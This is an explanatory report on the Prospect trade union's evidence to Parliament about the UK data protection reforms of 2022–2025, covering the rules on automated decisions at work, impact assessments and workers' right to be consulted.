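# The Prospect union's evidence on UK data protection reform and automated decisions at work

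## Prospect, the two Bills and the record of what the union said

Between 2021 and 2025, Conservative and then Labour governments reworked the UK's data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. Part of the reform concerned decisions made by software, which at work can include who gets an interview or faces a disciplinary hearing. In 2023 Prospect, a trade union for engineers, scientists, managers and technical specialists, warned Parliament that the reform would leave workers with less protection than they already had.

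Prospect was formed in November 2001, when a union of government scientists and specialists merged with one for engineers and managers in the power industry. In *Builders, not Blockers* (2025), a pamphlet defending public regulators, Prospect reports that it represents more than 156,000 workers across the public and private sectors. Many work in energy, and thousands more for bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive. The union also recruits in software, data analysis and AI, according to its *Future of work, technology and data*, so some members may well build the kind of tools used to manage other members' work.

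Andrew Pakes, then one of Prospect's deputy general secretaries and its research lead, told MPs in 2023 that the union's approach was to "embrace technology" and that the problem was how employers applied it. He gave GPS tracking as an example. Prospect represents people who work alone, outdoors or in risky places, and it sees the value of letting an employer locate someone who has stopped answering the radio. But it has objected in negotiations when managers wanted to use the same location data in performance reviews.

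In return for that welcome, the union wants workers to have a say, and it was asking for this before the reform began. In February 2020 Shillibeer (2020) reported its call for a right to "challenge and codetermination". This right would let employees and their representatives check how an employer used their data in making decisions and help oversee the employer's plans for that data, for example through seats on ethics committees.

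### What the law covers

The UK GDPR is the United Kingdom's general data protection law, which the country kept from EU law after Brexit and has amended since. It applies to organisations that handle information about identifiable people, so it covers employers when they store CVs, log door passes or score their staff's output. Organisations must have a legal ground for using the data and must tell people how they use it. A regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces the rules.

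Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricted solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if software reaches it without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when a person takes a real part in reaching the decision rather than routinely approving what the software proposes. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the written assessment of risks and safeguards that an organisation must make before a high-risk use of personal data. A subject access request is a person's request for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them.

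None of these rules is specific to employment. Pakes told MPs that he would probably have put the rules on workplace software in an employment Bill, but the government had chosen to bring forward a data protection Bill.

### From consultation to Act

The Conservative government opened its consultation, "Data: a new direction", in September 2021 and published its response in June 2022. It introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on 18 July 2022. MPs were due to hold the second reading, the first general debate on a Bill, on 5 September. That day the Conservative Party announced Liz Truss as its new leader, and the government dropped the debate so that ministers could reconsider the Bill. The Bill never reached a committee, so UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022), the official page of its papers, lists no written evidence.

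On 8 March 2023 ministers withdrew that Bill and replaced it with the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill. Much of the text was the same, according to Woodhouse and Conway's House of Commons Library briefing, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023). Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, presented it as a way to cut paperwork for business and forecast that it would add £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years. The Bill had its second reading on 17 April, and a committee of MPs examined it between 10 and 23 May. The government carried it over into the next session of Parliament, where it lost the "No. 2" from its title. The Commons passed it on 29 November 2023 and it entered the Lords on 6 December. It had not completed its passage when the Prime Minister called the 2024 general election, so it fell. Here, "the 2022–24 Bill" refers to all versions,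 because most of the text carried over from one to the next.

Labour won the election and introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Wilkins, of the law firm Wordley Partnership, describes it as essentially a revised version of the Conservative Bill without several of its provisions. It dropped the changes to DPIAs and the new ground for refusing "vexatious" subject access requests, but kept the rules on automated decisions. The official table of stages published with the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) shows that the Bill reached the Commons on 6 February 2025 and, from 12 May, went back and forth between the Houses for a month, largely over AI and copyright. It received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

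Prospect gave its evidence to Parliament on the reform in May 2023, to a committee considering the No. 2 Bill. This was two years before the Act and under a different government. Labour's later Bill did not include the changes to DPIAs that the union had criticised.

### The session of 10 May 2023

Once a Bill has passed its second reading in the Commons, a Public Bill Committee of MPs goes through it clause by clause. Some committees hear witnesses first, and this one used its first two sittings, both on 10 May, to do so. In the timetable that Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces, Prospect and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, had a single slot ending at 3.55 pm. They followed the National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan Police, and three legal and human rights organisations came after them. The transcript, which Streetguide republishes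 from Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, shows that they started at about 3.20, so Prospect and the TUC shared about 35 minutes.

Pakes spoke for Prospect and also represented trade unions on an OECD expert panel on AI. Mary Towers, an employment rights policy officer who had led the TUC's project on AI at work, appeared alongside him. Stephanie Peacock, the Labour shadow minister, asked seven of the sixteen questions, more than anyone else. Sir John Whittingdale, the minister in charge of the Bill, asked one, and Damian Collins, Chi Onwurah and Mark Eastwood asked the rest. Eastwood, a Conservative, declared that he was a member of Prospect.

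Pakes mainly wanted the new law to at least retain the checks and balances of the existing one, and perhaps to enhance them so that working people had a say in how employers introduced technology. He worried that the Bill diluted the protection against automated decisions and weakened DPIAs and the consultation that goes with them. He also argued that consent to the use of data should meet a stricter standard in an employment relationship than in a shop. When Whittingdale asked whether the legislation, "if we get this right", would benefit Prospect's members through growth and jobs, Pakes agreed that this should be the goal but said the minister's "if" was doing "a lot of heavy lifting".

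The two witnesses broadly agreed, but they did not address the same points. Peacock asked Towers about the new test for refusing a subject access request, and only Towers answered. Towers also said that unions should be able to act for workers collectively over their data, that workers should have a right to data equal to their employer's, and that trade deals should not block access to source code. Pakes did not disagree with any of this, but his silence on a shared panel is weak evidence of Prospect's policy. It is safer to attribute to Prospect only what Pakes himself told the committee, and the rest to the TUC.

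The form of the evidence limits it too. Pakes was answering other people's questions, a few minutes at a time. He cited no clause of the Bill by number and proposed no wording for an amendment, so readers have to match his objections to the text by subject. The hearing also did not lead to changes of the kind he wanted. Woodhouse and Conway record that nearly all the committee's votes were on the data protection part of the Bill, and that all of Labour's amendments to that part failed.

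### Earlier statements

Pakes had already given evidence to MPs in 2022, for a select committee inquiry into the labour market after the pandemic. The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee ran the inquiry, which was not examining a Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *AI adopted without due consideration for workers, MPs told*, Pakes said that employers had brought in digital systems quickly during the pandemic and had spent less time scrutinising them. He described software that shows workers how long a task should take, and said it was unclear how managers used those timings to judge who is a good worker. He argued that health and safety law deals with physical harm, and that the country had no adequate legal framework for harm from the use of people's data.

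He also told that committee that most firms buy their management software off the shelf, often from countries with different labour rights, and that a product can gain monitoring functions after staff have grown used to it. He returned to both points in May 2023. But the 2022 evidence, as Computer Weekly reports it, was about gaps in existing law. It suggests that Prospect already thought workers were under-protected, but does not show what the union thought of the government's proposals.

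In *Surveillance isn't new*, a March 2022 article on the Labour-supporting website LabourList, Pakes wrote that workers' rights over their data were "under threat from deregulation by the government", and that some people wished to scrap the right to human review of decisions made by algorithms. The first Bill was still four months away, so he was responding to the direction of policy. Much of the article was about measures other than legislation. Prospect wanted the ICO to update its guidance for employers, and data to be a subject of collective bargaining on the same footing as pay.

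The union was already training its representatives along those lines. Its guide to digital technology at work (Prospect, 2021) included an overview of the law and a checklist of questions to ask during a DPIA. Computer Weekly reported that the guidance called for collective agreements committing employers to involve the union at every stage of introducing a new technology. On its campaign pages, Prospect also asked the ICO to be much clearer about the role of workers when employers use their data in new ways. These materials show that the concern with consultation was established policy by the time Pakes raised it in committee, though none of them was evidence to Parliament.

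### Where Prospect is missing

No response from Prospect to the 2021 consultation has been found. The TUC (2021) responded on behalf of 48 unions with more than 5.5 million members in total. Prospect did not follow up its May 2023 appearance with a written submission. UK Parliament lists 41 pieces of written evidence on the No. 2 Bill, including some from Sky, Which? and the Open Rights Group. None is from Prospect or the TUC, and the only trade union on the list is the British Medical Association.

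Prospect also did not sign either of the two prominent joint letters against the reform. The first, dated 7 March 2023 and available from Rights and Security International (2023), asked Donelan to scrap the Bill and start again. Two unions signed it, the App Drivers & Couriers Union and United Tech and Allied Workers. The second, *Data Use and Access Bill*, went to the Commons committee on Labour's Bill in early 2025 and dealt only with automated decisions. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, signed it with thirteen others, none of whom represented a trade union.

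There is no known submission, briefing or letter from Prospect on the 2024–25 Bill. One reason may be that the Commons committee heard no witnesses. Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that it invited written evidence but went straight to line-by-line consideration at its first sitting, as is usual for a Bill that starts in the Lords. The union remained interested in AI. In August 2023 Prospect (2023) called for clearer rules on AI at work and for unions to have a place at the government's AI summit, but did not mention the data Bill. Bectu's *Protecting creative workers from the impact of AI* (2025) records that Prospect's section for the creative industries was backing a TUC manifesto on AI and copyright in March 2025.

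Prospect may also have been content to let the TUC speak for it. Pakes's LabourList article mentions a TUC working group in which member unions shared information on AI and set out a policy agenda. Even so, the TUC's documents are not Prospect's. The TUC's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), a briefing published the month after the hearing, urged MPs to oppose looser record-keeping rules and a change to the "legitimate interest" test for using data. Pakes had raised neither issue with the committee.

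Pakes left Prospect for Parliament. UK Parliament's *Andrew Pakes* lists him as the Labour and Co-operative MP for Peterborough since 4 July 2024, and in a June 2025 debate, reproduced by Beyond the Vote, he referred to the Prospect post as his previous role. He was therefore a government backbencher throughout the passage of the 2025 Act, and his statements and votes since the election are his own, not the union's.

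## Decisions made without a human: what Prospect feared and what the law now says

The protection that Pakes said the Bill would dilute was mainly in Article 22 of the UK GDPR. That rule was narrow and had wide exceptions, so how much workers stood to lose depends on its details.

### The old Article 22

The UK GDPR keeps the official title of the EU law it came from, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). In June 2022, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing included profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict, for example, how well they will work.

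Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Turning down a job applicant would normally count as a similarly significant effect. Four lawyers at Latham & Watkins, writing in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), give recruitment without human involvement as an example. But Article 22 did not apply if a manager really made the decision and the software only advised, even if the advice was poor.

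An employer could still leave a significant decision entirely to software, but only if the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, domestic law required or authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. An employer relying on contract or consent had to let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where the law authorised the decision, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018), instead required the employer to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask the employer to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated.

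Stricter rules covered special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Even an employer covered by one of the exceptions could base the decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it also needed suitable safeguards.

### Articles 22A to 22D

The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with four articles. Article 22A of the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* writes the test of "meaningful human involvement" into the legislation. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act keeps the test of legal or similarly significant effect, and calls a decision that meets it a "significant decision".

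Article 22B still bans solely automated decisions, but mainly significant ones based entirely or partly on special category data. Organisations may fully automate these only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Organisations also cannot justify solely automated decisions by "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime, that Parliament approved in advance.

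For everything else, the general restriction has gone. An employer no longer has to fit a solely automated decision into one of three exceptions, and can rely on any ordinary legal ground for using data. According to the Latham & Watkins lawyers, the ICO thought the most significant effect was that organisations could now use the "legitimate interests" ground, which lets them use data for their own purposes as long as the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh those purposes.

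In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision made by software alone. The organisation must give the person affected information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. This intervention differs from the human involvement in Article 22A, which is part of making the decision and can take it outside these rules. The person can ask for intervention after the software has made the decision.

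Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions count as similarly significant. They can also add to the safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but they cannot amend Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

Labour took most of this from the Conservatives. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, describes the ministerial powers as inherited from the earlier Bill in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. The charity also recalls that Baroness Jones, then in opposition, tabled an amendment to the 2022–24 Bill under which a human review would count only if the reviewer understood the data and had the competence, training and authority to change the decision. She later spoke for the government on Labour's Bill, but the Act contains no such minimum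 standard. Prospect's 2023 objections on automated decisions therefore apply to the 2025 Act almost as directly as to the Bill Pakes was discussing.

### When the change took effect, and the guidance on it

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026. The old law still applies to decisions taken before that date.

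Guidance on the new law has been slower to arrive. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and said it would withdraw the previous version only once it had finalised the new one. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that since 12 May the regulator has also had a duty to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Employers have therefore had the new freedom for ten months with only draft guidance on its limits.

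The test for meaningful human involvement is unlikely to change much. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before it applies and the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The ICO says its guidance took the same approach under the old Article 22. Much of what Baroness Jones had wanted in statute is therefore in guidance instead, which ministers could override by regulations.

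### Prospect's argument, step by step

Put in order, Pakes's case against the Bill runs roughly as follows:

1. Software already influences who gets hired, promoted, disciplined and dismissed.
2. These decisions are grave for the people concerned.
3. Existing law gives workers some protection when software is involved.
4. The Bill lowers that protection, so workers will end up worse off.

There is now good evidence that software makes some hiring decisions rather than just influencing them. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. In one ICO case study, a hiring manager has been trained to review every candidate's score but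 studies the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

There is less evidence about people already in work. In the House of Commons' *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Second sitting)* (2023), Pakes said that about a third of Prospect's members reported some form of digital monitoring, and that the union had increasingly seen people disciplined based on door records, email use or tracking software. He also said that the union had examples of software hiring and firing people, but he did not describe any. Much of what worried Prospect's members was never covered by the old Article 22 or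 its replacement. For example, neither applies if a manager reads a door log and issues a warning, because the software influenced the decision but did not make it.

Hardly anyone disputes that such decisions are serious. Even techUK, the technology industry's trade association, classes employment decisions and mortgage reviews as high-risk uses in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Smaller decisions, such as a low performance score or the loss of a preferred shift, are harder to judge because they may add up to something serious. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass*, the regulator's draft lists effects on employment among the signs of a significant decision. However, ministers could exclude particular kinds of decision by regulation. The Public Law Project fears that they might exclude interim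 steps, such as software suspending a benefit payment pending a fraud investigation. An employee whom software suspends pending a disciplinary hearing would be in a similar position.

### What Article 22 could do for workers

It is harder to say whether the old law protected anyone in practice, but the best evidence that it could comes from the Netherlands. Uber had shut several drivers, some of them British, out of its app after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its international headquarters. Uber replied that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021.

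On 4 April 2023, five weeks before Pakes gave evidence, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions, so they were solely automated and Article 22 of the EU GDPR applied. It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how the decisions had been made. The UK version of Article 22 was then almost identical in wording.

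The ruling shows that judges could test an employer's assurance that a human was in charge. But the remedy was slow. The drivers began their case in 2020 and won mainly an explanation on appeal. Few workers could bring such a claim without the backing of a union or campaign group.

In Britain, the regulator's findings suggest that many employers did not realise the rules applied to them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. Pakes was right that the law contained a protection, but there is little sign that employers widely observed it.

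His claim that the Bill lowered the protection is the strongest part of the argument. Ministers presented the change as clarification. Baroness Jones told the Lords in December 2024 that the aim was to "make sure that there is meaningful human involvement" and to ensure that machines were not deciding people's futures. The Public Law Project answers that the definition is separate from the restriction. Writing "meaningful" into the definition makes it harder for an employer to pass off a token sign-off as a human decision, but an employer no longer needs a human decision unless it uses special category data.

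Business lawyers at Latham & Watkins also expected the Bill to give employers more flexibility over automated decisions on wages, bonuses, benefits and dismissals, and presented this as an advantage. They advised employers to review any AI output that might materially affect staff.

Article 22C now puts the safeguards in one place and applies them to every significant decision that software takes alone, and supporters of reform can point to this. The Public Law Project argues that the safeguards add nothing new. It says that Article 22C is less clear than the old section 14 about when and how an organisation must notify someone, and that it does not expressly require a personal explanation. The ban on using special category data does not reassure the charity either, because other information can act as a proxy for that data. It cites the algorithm that downgraded A-level results in England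 in 2020, which harmed poorer students without using any sensitive data.

### A hypothetical: twenty names and six minutes

Suppose an employer uses software to score and rank 200 staff on output and error rates, and to propose the bottom 20 for dismissal. A manager scrolls through the list for six minutes and approves every name. Unfair dismissal law would also apply, but this example concerns only data protection.

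Six minutes for 20 people leaves 18 seconds each. The manager may have had the authority to strike out names, but did not weigh any individual case. Under the ICO's test, this approval is a rubber stamp, so the decisions are solely automated whether they were made before or after 5 February 2026.

If the employer acted on 4 February 2026, it needed one of the three exceptions. It would struggle to show that using software to make the choice was necessary to perform an employment contract, because managers can make such choices themselves. No law authorised the method. Explicit consent would be doubtful too, because staff can hardly refuse their employer freely. Pakes made a similar point about consent at work. The employer had probably broken Article 22 simply by deciding in this way.

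If the employer acted a day later, it could rely on legitimate interests, as long as it had weighed its reasons against the effect on staff. It would have to tell the 20 people about the decision and give them a way to make representations, reach a human and contest the result. If it did all this, it would comply with Articles 22A to 22D. The workers could previously object that software should not have chosen them at all, whereas now they can ask a person to review the decision. Article 22C does not expressly delay the dismissals during that review.

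An employer that wrongly treated the manager's click as a human decision, and so offered no safeguards, would be in breach on either date. This may be the most common case, given what the ICO found in recruitment, and the reform changes less for these workers than Prospect feared.

The answer would change if the score included sickness absence, because the employer would then be using health data and the ban in Article 22B would probably apply, much as the old restriction did. If instead the manager spent two days reading files and talking to the people concerned, and took seven names off the list, the decision would be a human one. The other 13 would then have no rights under these articles in either version of the law, even though the software had put them on the list.

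The law is unsettled when a manager takes some care but nearly always follows the ranking. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. UK courts may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it. The new duty to consider profiling could lead them to a similar conclusion, though the Latham & Watkins lawyers found it unclear what the duty meant in practice.

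### Growth, and the comparison with other countries

The case for less protection is that the old restriction held back the benefits of automation. techUK says software can make decisions faster and more consistent, and cites a Department for Work and Pensions estimate that the department's fraud-detection models could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The Information Commissioner also welcomed the proposals, saying they struck "a good balance" between the benefits of automation and protection for special category data.

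techUK's examples do not fit the change in the law very well. It says that most automated decisions are low-risk, such as personalising a service or speeding up a login, but these have no significant effect on anyone and so Article 22 had never restricted them. The briefing gives no example of a benefit from automated dismissal or discipline. It also accepts that a right to human review must play a role in significant decisions. The gap between techUK and Prospect is therefore smaller than their positions on the Bill suggest: it is mostly about whether a human should take part before the decision or be available afterwards.

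Sir John Whittingdale put this argument to Pakes in a question about growth and jobs. Pakes queried the minister's "if" but accepted what he called "the big principle". He cited a saying from the Swedish trade union movement that workers have more to fear from old machines than from new ones. But he wanted the checks and balances to be "balanced, not one-sided", because individuals are severely harmed when legislators misjudge these safeguards. His examples were the A-level results and the Post Office, which prosecuted sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software. People decided to prosecute, so the Post Office case supports his general point about trust in software better than it supports the case for Article 22.

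He also argued that the protections might help growth. He said that competitors with more automation and higher productivity tended to involve their workers more. He gave no figures, and even if the pattern holds, it does not show which causes the other. The minister did not explain in the exchange how looser rules on automated decisions would create jobs.

Pakes claimed that "just about all our major competitors", including the United States, were choosing greater scrutiny of AI and automated decisions while Britain was choosing less. This was a fair description of the EU in 2023, which was negotiating an AI Act that would class software for hiring and dismissal as high-risk. But it gave the United States too much credit. New York City was about to enforce a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, but the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022,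 was not binding, and Congress had passed nothing like Article 22.

The part of the claim about the United States is much less accurate now. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Some states have nevertheless tightened their rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal.

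In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act and a directive requiring that a human take any decision to end a platform worker's contract or close their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and making it easier for companies to use the contract exception in Article 22 of the EU GDPR. Even so, Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the British reforms of February 2026, on automated decisions and on reusing data for AI, the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit. Pakes's warning that Britain would stand out is still true in comparison with Europe, but no longer in comparison with the US federal government.

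## Impact assessments and the duty to consult workers

Much of the software that worried Prospect's members fell outside Article 22 because a manager made the final decision. But an employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using risky software, even if a person makes the decisions. Workers may be consulted at that stage, while the employer can still change its plans. Pakes discussed DPIAs in four separate answers in May 2023.

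### What Article 35 requires

Under Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the "controller" must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any use of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which at work is normally the employer. Uses that always need a DPIA include large-scale use of special category data, and systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

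That last case is wider than Article 22 was because it omits the word "solely", so it also applies when software evaluates staff and a manager then decides. The employer in the earlier example, who ranked 200 staff by output and error rates, would need a DPIA even if the manager spent two days reading their files.

In the assessment, the employer must describe what it plans to do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out how it will address them. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for their advice. It must carry out a review "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes. Pakes told MPs that DPIAs came with "regular reviews", but the law sets no interval. Article 35 does not require the employer to publish the assessment or show it to staff.

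Paragraph 9 requires the employer, "where appropriate", to ask "data subjects or their representatives" for their views on what it plans to do. Data subjects are the people whose data the organisation uses, in this case workers. The employer can also limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests or the security of its systems.

Prospect and the TUC described a firmer duty at the House of Commons hearing. Towers spoke of "an obligation on an employer to consult with workers or their representatives". Pakes said that data subjects "must be consulted and involved", directly or, where that was not practicable, through representatives. Neither mentioned "where appropriate". Because an employer can seek the views of either workers or their representatives, one that recognises a union could arguably comply by surveying staff without ever speaking to the union. The employer also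 does not have to act on the views it receives.

The union's written guidance has the same tendency. Prospect's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide for union representatives published in November 2020, quotes paragraph 9 without the words "where appropriate". Its *Digital technology* guide (2021) gives two versions of the duty. In one, employers must consult "in most cases" when they introduce technology that collects data to manage staff. In the other, they must consult whenever they extract workers' data, which goes well beyond what paragraph 9 requires.

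Still, "where appropriate" does not leave the choice entirely to the employer. According to the 2020 guide, the ICO says organisations should seek and document people's views unless they have a good reason not to. An employer that skips consultation should therefore be able to explain why. Prospect's checklist includes a question asking for this explanation, so the union evidently knew that the duty had exceptions.

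### When software at work is high-risk

The duties in Article 35 depend on whether processing is "high risk". On the morning of the hearing, the Information Commissioner had told the same committee that the Bill left it unclear what would count, and Peacock asked the two witnesses about this. Pakes thought existing law was already clear. He argued that software is high-risk if it can help decide who gets hired, promoted, disciplined or dismissed, and that the same is true of anything that affects a worker's standing, their contract, or the trust between them and their employer. He called this "a very clear definition of high risk".

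Pakes attributed the definition to recital 39 and said he would correct himself if he had picked the wrong one. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of the regulation, which help people interpret the articles but create no duties. Recital 39 was the wrong one, as it covers transparency and other general principles. The phrase he was recalling, about "material or non-material" harm, comes from recital 75, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 75 UK GDPR*. Prospect had cited the right recital in its 2020 guide.

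Recital 75 mostly supports his argument. It lists discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation among the possible harms, and mentions analysing or predicting someone's performance at work. But it covers risks "of varying likelihood and severity", not only high ones. The recital shows that management software can cause the kind of harm the law addresses, but the employer still has to judge how likely and how serious that harm is. A tool for swapping shifts might slightly affect a worker's standing without being high-risk.

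The article itself gives Pakes better support than either recital, because it always requires a DPIA for extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. Software that scores staff for promotion or dismissal will usually qualify. Prospect's 2020 guide also draws on guidelines from EU data protection regulators, who regard employees as vulnerable because they can rarely refuse their employer's use of their data. The union concluded that any technology for monitoring or assessing employees was "very likely" to require a DPIA. It gave door passes and trackers in company cars as examples, so its reading covers much of the monitoring that Article 22 did not cover. That claim is easier to defend than Pakes's definition, and it would have been enough for his purposes.

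### Software from abroad, and software that changes

One of Pakes's two practical reasons for caring about data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) was that employers rely on bought-in software, a point he had made to MPs in 2022. He now added that Prospect had taken part in a project that tracked more than 500 surveillance products on the international market. Most were designed for the United States or China. An employer may have little idea what data such a product collects or where it stores that data, and a DPIA obliges the employer to find out.

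He did not name the project, and the figure counts products on sale anywhere, so it doesn't show how many British employers use them. The argument hardly depends on the number, because even one imported product creates the problem if the buyer does not understand it. Prospect also warns in the 2020 guide that an employer cannot rely on the manufacturer's assessment, because the employer is responsible for assessing its own use. According to one of the recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Data protection impact assessment*, a supplier that handles data on an employer's behalf should help with the assessment if asked, though a small firm may not get much help from a global software company.

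His other reason was that products change after employers buy them. He said his own work computer had Office 365, which employers "get on day one", and that Microsoft later added a productivity score that could show managers how busy and productive their teams were. Microsoft then "rowed back". Prospect campaigned on this at the time, with a 2020 petition against what it saw as automatic surveillance in Office 365.

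The example shows why a single consultation is not enough. Staff who had no objection to email and word processing had not been asked about productivity scores. The duty in paragraph 11 to review a DPIA when the risk changes is meant for this situation, but it only helps if the employer notices that an update has added a function. Paragraph 11 also does not mention consultation. A union would have to argue that the new function was a new use of data and that paragraph 9 therefore applied again.

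### How Prospect wants representatives to use the process

Prospect wrote the 2020 guide with outside help, including from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which researches how technology changes jobs. IFOW (2020) describes the guide as a practical toolkit for all UK unions. Prospect advises representatives to first ask which DPIAs the employer has already made for staff data and how the union will take part in future ones. It then advises them to try to get union representatives written into the consultation procedure, collect members' views, and seek a role in signing off and reviewing each assessment.

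The two guides share a checklist of questions for the employer, which comes down to these:

- Why is it collecting the data, where does the data come from, and how will it be used?
- What risks has the employer found, both to individuals and to employees as a group, and how can it reduce them?
- If it has decided not to consult the union, what are its reasons?
- How will it review the system?
- How will it tell the union about data breaches?

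The 2021 guide adds a question asking employers that have made no DPIA why they haven't. It also tells representatives to check whether another company handles the data and whether the data goes overseas. The 2020 guide suggests changes representatives might ask for, such as collecting less data, deleting it sooner, letting people opt out or choosing a different product.

There is less evidence of what this has achieved. Prospect's 2021 guide describes employers that introduced GPS tracking on work devices without consulting anyone. The union asked to see the DPIA and asserted workers' right to a say, but the guide does not report the outcome. At BT, Prospect members set up a data rights sub-committee and won "useful assurances" about monitoring data and machine learning, although important issues were unresolved. The guide does not attribute those assurances to a DPIA.

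Peacock asked for examples of successful consultation through DPIAs. Towers praised Prospect's guidance and its training for representatives, but gave no case in which a DPIA had changed an employer's plans. She added that the TUC's member unions had found "a very low level of awareness among employers" of the obligation and what it involved, which weakens the claim that the existing duty was working well. Similarly, in polling for the TUC, only 31% of workers agreed that their workplace consulted staff before introducing new technology, according to *The New Frontier* (2021), a report by the APPG on the Future of Work, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The question was about new technology in general, so some of the other workers' employers may have had no duty to carry out a DPIA.

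Prospect's 2021 guide also recommends collective agreements, which can bind an employer to consult whether or not Article 35 applies. When Prospect released the guide in February 2022, Pakes said that governments would always lag behind in regulating technology, as Computer Weekly's *Union pushes for collective bargaining around technology and data* reported.

### What the Bill would have changed

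In 2022 the Conservative government planned to remove the requirement for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The law firm Wiggin explained that organisations would still have needed some way to identify and reduce risks, and that a DPIA would have remained an acceptable one. Ministers thought that DPIAs could be "a more prescriptive duplication of other risk assessments", as quoted by Computer Weekly. They also complained of box-ticking and of uniform rules that burdened small firms and start-ups most. But most respondents to the government's consultation found DPIAs helpful for identifying and reducing risk and opposed removing them, according to the official response quoted in the Law Gazette.

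The Bill kept a compulsory assessment but made it thinner. The government's marked-up text of the UK GDPR, available from UK Parliament, shows the main differences:

| | Existing law | The 2022–24 Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Data protection impact assessment | Assessment of high risk processing |
| Uses that always need one | Listed in Article 35(3) | No list in the article |
| Description | Systematic account of the planned use and its purposes | Summary of the purposes |
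| Justification | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary |
| High risk without safeguards | Employer must consult the ICO first | Employer may consult the ICO |
| Review | Where necessary, and at least when the risk changes | The same |

Pakes and Towers told MPs that the Bill would also weaken the duty to consult workers. Removing the list of high-risk processing would have hurt Prospect too, since the entry on automated evaluation is the best legal support for treating management software as high-risk. But the Bill kept the duty to review assessments, so Pakes's point about products that change supported data protection impact assessments in general more than it challenged this part of the Bill.

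The charity Public Law Project warned in *PLP Briefing DPDI Bill Report Stage* (2023) that organisations would often not have to consider fully whether their use of data was necessary and proportionate. More exactly, they would still have had to consider necessity, but not proportionality. This matters for surveillance because an employer might show that it needs to log every keystroke to measure typing speed, yet still intrude on its staff far more than the measurement justifies.

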